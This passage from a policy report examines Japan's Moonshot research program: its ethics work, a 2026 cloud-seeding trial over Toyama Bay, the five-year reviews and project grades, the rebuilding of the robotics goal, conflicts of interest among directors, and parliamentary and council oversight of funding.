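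The first outdoor trial took place in January 2026, sooner than planned. After a public meeting and talks with local governments, researchers made four flights over Toyama Bay and dropped up to 30 kilograms of dry ice into clouds each time. They had decided not to fly when the wind blew toward land or when forecasters expected heavy snow. JST considered the quantity too small to affect the surroundings.

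Residents still worried that successful control in one place might bring rain somewhere else. Matsuo, who reported on the trial for JST, said the program would need to consider rules for compensating people for unexpected damage. Such rules will matter far more for typhoon control than for a trial using 30 kilograms of dry ice.

The goal's ELSI unit also issued its rules for outdoor experiments late. The first edition, JST's *MS8における気象制御の研究開発に係る屋外実証実験のための実施ガイドライン要綱* (2026), came out on July 13, six months after the flights. It covers rainmaking and the control of heavy rain and typhoons, and it requires whoever runs an experiment to have sufficient scientific and technical ability. The program had interim principles before the trial, but it had not finished writing the procedures that the trial tested.

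### The other goals

The table compares the remaining goals, based mainly on reports their directors and agencies gave the Strategy Promotion Council in March 2026. The choice of model is a rough judgment.

| Goal | ELSI work | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| 2, disease prediction | A six-member group is writing a guideline for researchers, companies, regulators and the public | Embedded, possibly integrated later |
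| 3, AI robots | A study group with outside experts met each project and listed the issues | Stand-alone |
| 4, environment | Very little reported | None clear |
| 5, food | Very little reported, apart from early plans to study whether people would accept insects as food | None clear |
| 6, quantum computer | The project on applications is responsible | Embedded |
| 7, health | One ELSI adviser for the goal and ELSI staff in the projects, with joint meetings planned | Embedded |
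| 10, fusion | Nothing reported | None |

JST explained that the Goal 3 group set out only to list issues, not to write detailed guidelines. The group based its discussions on eight projects, and the program has since recruited new project managers under a new director. The list may still be useful because the group also tried to consider future robots.

Masahiro Kitagawa, the director of Goal 6, assigned ELSI to the applications project because a quantum computer will affect society through its uses. One use he expects around 2040 or somewhat later is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. He cited this as an example of what the machine could do, but did not mention it in his brief remarks on ELSI.

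For Goal 7, the hardest question may be when to treat people who are not yet ill. The goal's director, Toshio Hirano, said that intervening at that stage would become a serious ethical, legal and social problem.

### Whether the work changed anything

Some Japanese scholars of science and society object to how the government uses ELSI in general. They point out that ELSI work in Japan's part of the Human Genome Project mostly meant explaining genetics to the public. Policy documents have since treated ethical issues as obstacles to be removed so that society can benefit from a new technology. Humanities scholars then serve scientists, who can leave the ethical thinking to them. These critics see the same assumption in CSTI's promise that ELSI work would help Moonshot's results pass smoothly into use.

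This criticism applies fairly well to Goal 1, whose directors and advisers mostly discuss ELSI in terms of social acceptance, but less well to Goal 8, whose ELSI researchers have questioned the aim of control itself.

The best evidence of a practical effect also comes from Goal 8, where the need for consent slowed the research, at least for one season. In March 2026 Takaaki Umezawa, a business adviser on the Strategy Promotion Council, urged JST to run dozens of trials a year and doubted that flights over a bay needed much local consultation. Matsuo answered that JST also wanted more flights but had to win the understanding of local governments first.

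No agency told the council that ELSI work had stopped a project. Goal 7 had just ended one project, but its director and officials gave no ethical reason for this.

### The conditions of November 2025

On November 28, 2025, after five-year evaluations, CSTI continued Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 on conditions that included drawing up a policy for examining ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). The Headquarters for Healthcare Policy continued Goal 7 with an instruction to address ELSI concerns about controlling aging. The government made ELSI planning a condition of further work five years after funding began, although the 2019 working group had wanted it from the first call for proposals.

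The Strategy Promotion Council approved the answers for Goals 1, 2 and 6 in March 2026 and those for Goal 3 on July 14, according to CSTI. They vary a good deal:

- Goal 1 made social acceptance and international standards one of four layers of its management, and it will continue the exercises in attacking and defending avatars.
- Goal 2 promised to publish its guideline by March 2027.
- Goal 6 named the applications project as responsible, but its director gave no timetable or list of issues.
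- Goal 7 said that its ELSI adviser would hold meetings with the people responsible in each project. Hirano admitted that the goal had planned these for some time.

For Goal 3, CSTI's July summary gives examples of the answers on research and benchmarks but none on ELSI.

In March, the council did not press for answers about these plans under any of the goals. Members asked about published papers, startups, women in senior posts and the next generation of managers. On Goal 1, their question closest to ELSI was whether some industries accept avatars more readily than others.

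## Reviews, project cuts and accountability, 2022 to 2026

The ethics conditions of November 2025 came with a larger decision about whether the research should continue. By the end of that year, the government had made this decision for seven goals and continued all of them. Within the goals, directors and agencies stopped parts of some projects and moved others out of the program, and JST rebuilt Goal 3 under a new director.

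### How the reviews work

CSTI's operating guidelines require agencies to arrange outside reviews in a goal's third and fifth years, and in its eighth and tenth years if the research continues. In other years, each agency assesses its own work.

JST reviews projects in years three, five and eight. The program director grades them with help from advisers. An S means the project carried out a sound plan and exceeded expectations, an A means its plan and results are broadly adequate, and a B means something needs fixing. The director considers whether the project's aims suit the goal, how its progress compares with work in Japan and abroad, and whether it is likely to meet its next milestones. Private funding, data sharing, international collaboration and the boldness of the ideas also count.

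JST reports the grades to its Governing Committee, a panel drawn mostly from universities and industry. The committee must discuss any proposal to stop a project.

To review the whole program under a goal, JST asks a group of technical experts to examine the work, and the Governing Committee then gives an overall verdict. The reviewers also judge how the director chooses projects, uses money and supervises managers.

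CSTI conducts a separate five-year evaluation, following the steps in the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 CSTI５年目評価実施要領* (2024). The director and the agency report to CSTI's expert members. Cabinet Office officials collect the members' questions and draft a result. The director answers the questions at another meeting, and then the full council decides.

The members are supposed to judge how well the director understands the goal's progress and problems, not how each project is doing. This approach follows from treating a goal's projects as one portfolio, but it also means that a director can get a good review by explaining well why the goal is behind. The members also check the plan for the next five years.

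### What grades the projects received

Toshio Fukuda, then director of Goal 3, reviewed the goal's first four projects with 14 advisers in July 2023. The projects received one S, one A and two Bs, according to JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和5年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*.

Two projects received a B. One was Keiji Nagatani's project on robots for disaster sites and the moon. The reviewers saw no benefit from pursuing both uses at once, so they stopped the lunar half. The other was Kanako Harada's project on robots that do scientific experiments. It had no clear way to reach its 2025 milestones.

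Goal 1 did better in August 2025, with four S grades and three As, according to JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標1）*. Hiroaki Kitano, who had told the Visionary Council what a good moonshot goal looks like, was one of the 12 advisers. Some comments were harsher than the grades. Fumio Shimpo's project on safe avatars received an A even though its face recognition, used alone, fell short of international standards. Takeshi Matsumura's project on reliable remote control also received an A, although it had not worked out an overall design for its next stage.

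Reviewers gave Goal 2's five projects one S, three As and one B that month, according to JST's *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プロジェクト外部評価（中間評価）について（目標2）*. The B went to a project on viral infections that had produced few results on its central idea of sorting infections by how the body responds. The S went to Hideki Katagiri's diabetes project, whose researchers had found a way to increase insulin-producing cells in animals by stimulating a nerve. The reviewers gave it the top grade even though they said someone still had to confirm that its results could be reproduced.

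In total, these 16 reviews produced six S grades, seven As and three Bs. None of them ended a whole project.

### Goals 4 and 5 in 2024

Some of the clearest cuts were in Goal 4, on the environment. NEDO had accepted some of the goal's projects on a trial basis, and after the third-year review it stopped some and spun others out. Kenji Yamaji, the goal's director, described the results at CSTI's hearing in April 2024.

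One team had found a promising way to turn carbon dioxide from the air into useful chemicals, but the process could never reach a scale that would matter for global warming. The team left the program and began working with companies to use exhaust gas instead. Of two other projects, one kept its method of capturing carbon dioxide but lost its work on using the gas, and the other lost one of its capture methods. Yamaji hoped to link what remained of the two.

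The chemicals project failed as a climate technology but produced something that companies wanted, which is roughly how the portfolio was supposed to work.

Kohei Itoh, a CSTI member, asked Yamaji whether people who had lost focus were being replaced under the goal. Yamaji agreed that there was little turnover. A NEDO official added that, among the 1,041 people involved, younger researchers came and went often.

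Kazuhiro Chiba, the director of Goal 5, was much stricter. He had told every project manager to become self-reliant within two years, by the end of fiscal 2025. A manager could do this by starting a company, raising outside money, helping to set an international standard, or moving work into another public program. When Mamoru Mitsuishi asked whether everyone could manage it, Chiba replied that those who did not would be unable to continue. Later in the hearing, he said he did not mean that the work would end after two years, and that the deadline was meant to show what was still missing.

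CSTI continued Goal 5 on June 3, 2024, and Goal 4 the same year. It kept the targets of both goals and told the people running them to keep revising their portfolios.

NEDO put its own program to a panel of five outsiders that October, after CSTI's hearings were over. The panel scored it from 0 to 3 on eight points:

| What the panel judged | Score |
|---|---|
| Purpose and place of the program | 3.0 |
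| Path to practical use | 2.4 |
| Patents and standards | 2.8 |
| Long-term aims and outlook | 3.0 |
| Research targets and results | 2.8 |
| Organization | 2.8 |
| Division of costs with those who benefit | 2.6 |
| Research plan | 3.0 |

The average is 2.8, and no member scored any item below 2. The lowest score reflects the problem that few customers will pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air unless governments create a market. The panel asked for more official help with this.

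### The decisions of 2025 and the goals still waiting

On October 6, 2025, the Strategy Promotion Council discussed the outside review of Goal 7, which covers health. The Cabinet Office's *第17回 ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議（懇談会） 議事次第* (2025) allotted 45 minutes to the entire meeting, including an item on the council's own procedures. The healthcare headquarters then continued the goal.

CSTI considered Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 on November 28 and continued all four with changed targets. In a one-page summary, it said that Goal 1 had progressed more than expected and the other three had progressed steadily. Under Goal 2, researchers had found very early markers of pancreatic cancer. Under Goal 6, they had produced what CSTI called the world's first logical qubit of its kind, a unit of quantum information that can withstand some errors. The new aim for Goal 6 is a small or partly fault-tolerant quantum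 computer.

The summary described Goal 1's new targets as an upward revision, which is only partly convincing because two of them now focus on patients and people with disabilities.

Goals 8 (weather) and 9 (mental health) complete their fifth year in March 2027. JST scheduled its outside reviews for April and June 2026, and CSTI's members held their first hearing on July 23. According to CSTI's schedule, the full council should decide between October and December 2026. Its next listed meeting, on December 9, had not taken place when this report was written.

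### What the agencies cut and added

The table covers the seven goals that have had a five-year evaluation. JST counted 35 projects under Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 together, and subtracting those under the first three leaves 12 for Goal 6.

| Goal | Projects | Ended, cut or spun out | Added, joined or replaced | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 at first, 7 by 2025 | None reported | 4 added from 2022; more joint work between projects | To cover devices inside the body and social acceptance |
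| 2 | 5 | None reported | Deputy managers added | To train the next managers |
| 3 | 4 at first, 11 over five years | Lunar half of one project | 7 added; 14 new managers chosen in 2026 | No benefit from combining disaster and lunar work; later, rapid advances abroad |
| 4 | About 7 on capturing carbon dioxide, 3 on marine plastics, others on nitrogen | 1 carbon project spun out, parts of 2 others cut; plastics projects reduced to 2 | 5 added in 2022 | Too small in scale; weak work on using carbon dioxide; new interest in natural processes |
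| 5 | Total not given at the 2024 hearing | None reported there | Some managers replaced | To bring in new people |
| 6 | 12 | Research topics narrowed | Five types of quantum computer now compete | To build working machines by 2030 |
| 7 | 12 in January 2025 | 1 ended by March 2026 | None reported | No ethical reason given |

### How Goal 3 was rebuilt

At CSTI's hearing on April 24, 2025, JST reported that Goal 3's projects were on course for their five-year milestones, but said that the goal's research and organization needed a fundamental overhaul.

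Since 2020, companies in the United States and China had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and investing enormous sums. The Strategy Promotion Council had warned that Japan faced growing competition from Nvidia, Tesla and China. JST proposed "selection and concentration", a phrase critics also use to describe what is wrong with Japanese science policy. It wanted to focus on robots that live alongside people, merge some of the work on scientific robots into that effort, and spin out the work on robots for harsh environments.

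Fukuda defended his approach, telling CSTI that foreign humanoids could walk but not look after a person, and that they were mostly repeating what Honda's ASIMO had done years before. His teams had developed a way for robots to learn movements from a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual data and to react in real time.

The members were not fully persuaded. Yasuhiro Sato said that robots with fingertips 300 times as sensitive as a human's were already in use, while Goal 3 seemed to aim only at matching people. Hiroaki Suga had asked ChatGPT about Japan's position, and its answer was that the country was strong in hardware but behind in connected software and startups. Fukuda thought ChatGPT did not understand the subject. Suga also wanted hardware and AI specialists to form joint teams, because each project was trying to do both jobs alone.

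JST's outside reviewers found much the same problem. In *ムーンショット型研究開発事業 令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）*, they praised many individual results but doubted that Fukuda's central idea, that AI and robots should evolve together, had reached the researchers. Most results stayed within single projects, and some projects concentrated on near-term business when they should have looked toward 2050. The overall grade was that the outlook for some milestones was uncertain or that expected results had not appeared. JST lists research costs of about 26 billion yen for the 11 projects.

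The Governing Committee met to review the program on November 27, 2025, one day before CSTI's decision. In its evaluation, CSTI reported steady progress on all three kinds of robot and attributed the overhaul mainly to events abroad. The teams did build prototypes, so CSTI's account and the reviewers' can both be true. But CSTI's account makes the overhaul look like a response to bad luck, when the reviewers had also found a management problem.

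CSTI deleted all three of the goal's 2030 targets but left the 2050 targets unchanged. The deleted targets were a robot that at least 90 percent of people would feel comfortable acting alongside under set rules, a robot that could seek scientific principles for a specific problem, and a robot that could work on its own under human supervision in specific conditions.

One of the two new targets for 2030 is a prototype humanoid that can complete a series of tasks at a particular kind of site, such as a factory or care home. People may help it, but it must adapt to changes and be good enough to attract private investment. The other target is to "establish the basics" of a humanoid that can handle any situation. An outsider could test whether the prototype meets the first target, but the second is vague enough that probably no one would declare it missed.

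A new program director took over Goal 3 in December 2025. JST (2026) announced on May 15 that it had chosen 14 managers from 53 applications for new projects. The Strategy Promotion Council approved the goal's new plans on July 14, though CSTI had wanted approval by the end of March. The goal will also receive extra money for more research topics, prototypes and AI researchers.

### Why Goal 1 kept its projects

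Norihiro Hagita, the director of Goal 1, took nearly the opposite approach. He told CSTI at the same April hearing that programs usually replace some managers after the first phase, but he preferred to make the existing ones work together. For two years he had held what he called "survival" meetings, where they had to look for ways to combine their work.

This produced some useful combinations. Hiroshi Ishiguro's and Ryota Kanai's teams, for instance, were preparing a clinical trial of technology to help people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes the body, speak fluently and move objects. But the Strategy Promotion Council did not see a strong connection between remote-controlled avatars, brain-machine interfaces and devices inside the body. It asked whether it was time to rebuild the program.

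Takahiro Ueyama, by then a Cabinet Office adviser, worried that actual developments were overtaking the 2030 targets. Yumiko Kajiwara, a CSTI member, asked why companies weren't paying more if the technology was so close to use. Hagita answered that startups and other companies were already involved and had raised roughly 10 billion yen or more, though he showed no supporting figures.

Suga complained about the 5.5 trillion yen market forecast, which Hagita himself had presented as a hopeful figure that he would revise every year. Such a forecast is poor evidence for continuing a goal, though it may do little harm in a research plan.

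Merging projects keeps experienced teams together and avoids wasting work. It also spares the director from telling anyone that their project has failed. Goal 1's good grades would make Hagita's choice defensible if he had not been the official evaluator.

### Can directors judge their own projects?

A JST director helps choose the projects, supervises them and then grades them, so poor results reflect on the director too. Hagita's reviews took place three months before CSTI decided whether his goal should continue.

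The grades don't prove that directors are lenient, since Fukuda gave two of his first four projects a B and cut half of one. A director who visits the laboratories also knows things that an outsider would miss in a short meeting. But the later review of Goal 3 shows a weakness in this arrangement. Fukuda could judge each project well, but he was badly placed to notice that his own idea was not uniting them.

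JST's safeguard is the Governing Committee, although one of the committee's eight members in the Goal 3 review was an adviser to JST. BRAIN added another check in its 2023 rules for Goal 5. Reviewers who had not graded the projects examined whether the project grades were sound, and neither the director nor the director's advisers could join the program review. JST could adopt the same rule fairly easily.

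Conflicts of interest can also come from a director's employer. Yamaji headed RITE, a research institute that took part in a Goal 4 project he oversaw. The guidelines allow such ties if the agency finds them necessary and reasonable. The official argument is that a strict ban would keep out some of Japan's best researchers, which is plausible in a small field. However, the agency only has to publish its judgment on these ties "as necessary", and it would be better to publish it every time.

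### Moving targets and missing benchmarks

All seven goals continued after the five-year evaluation. Because CSTI designed the program for research that often fails, this suggests that the evaluation serves mainly to correct goals and hardly at all to end them. However, the goals run to 2040 or 2050, and five years is early to give up on them.

Changing the targets makes the record harder to assess, because nobody will now find out whether Goal 3 would have met the old ones. The guidelines allow changes when technology or society moves on, and holding the goal to a robotics plan from 2020 would have been foolish. But CSTI could have graded the old targets before deleting them, for example by estimating how many people already felt comfortable with the robots.

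Benchmarks would help because they allow comparison even after a target changes. In February 2024 the Cabinet Office asked directors to show where their research stood internationally. Chiba already had a separate team doing this for Goal 5, and Mutsuko Hatano, a CSTI member, wanted the same for the other goals. Yet in November 2025 CSTI still had to make benchmarks a condition of continuing Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6.

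The replies vary in quality. CSTI reported in July 2026 that Goal 6 would track the number of physical qubits and their error rate, which anyone can compare with those of a rival machine. Goal 3 will compare how adaptable its robots are and how well they use force and touch, using yearly surveys of work elsewhere and demonstrations in milestone years. This is a reasonable start, but without numbers, the demonstrations could show only what the robots do well.

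The government has improved the order of the reviews. The Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 CSTI5年目評価について* (2024) treated the agencies' outside reviews as separate from CSTI's evaluation. For Goals 8 and 9, JST scheduled the outside reviews before CSTI's first hearing, so members could question the directors about the findings.

### Who controls the money

The agencies' standing funds let a director back a promising project without waiting for the next national budget. But the Diet, Japan's parliament, approves the money when it enters a fund and does not vote each year on how an agency spends it.

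Much of the regular oversight therefore falls to the Strategy Promotion Council. A senior Cabinet Office politician chairs it, and CSTI says it meets only two or three times a year. Its membership also overlaps with CSTI's. Kajiwara, for example, attended both March 2026 meetings where the council reviewed responses to the conditions CSTI had set for the goals. Her knowledge of what CSTI had wanted is useful, but the council is not a very independent check.

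The official response to concerns about accountability is openness. The guidelines call for the council's minutes and the agencies' reviews to be public in principle, and agencies must publish how they acted on the results. This is useful, since the harshest findings about Goal 3 come from JST's own published review. But publication only helps if someone can act on the findings, and CSTI is scheduled to decide only once, in year five, whether to continue or end a goal. After that, the next required outside reviews of Goals 1, 2, 3 and 6 are in year eight, around 2028, and the agencies keep the power to stop projects.
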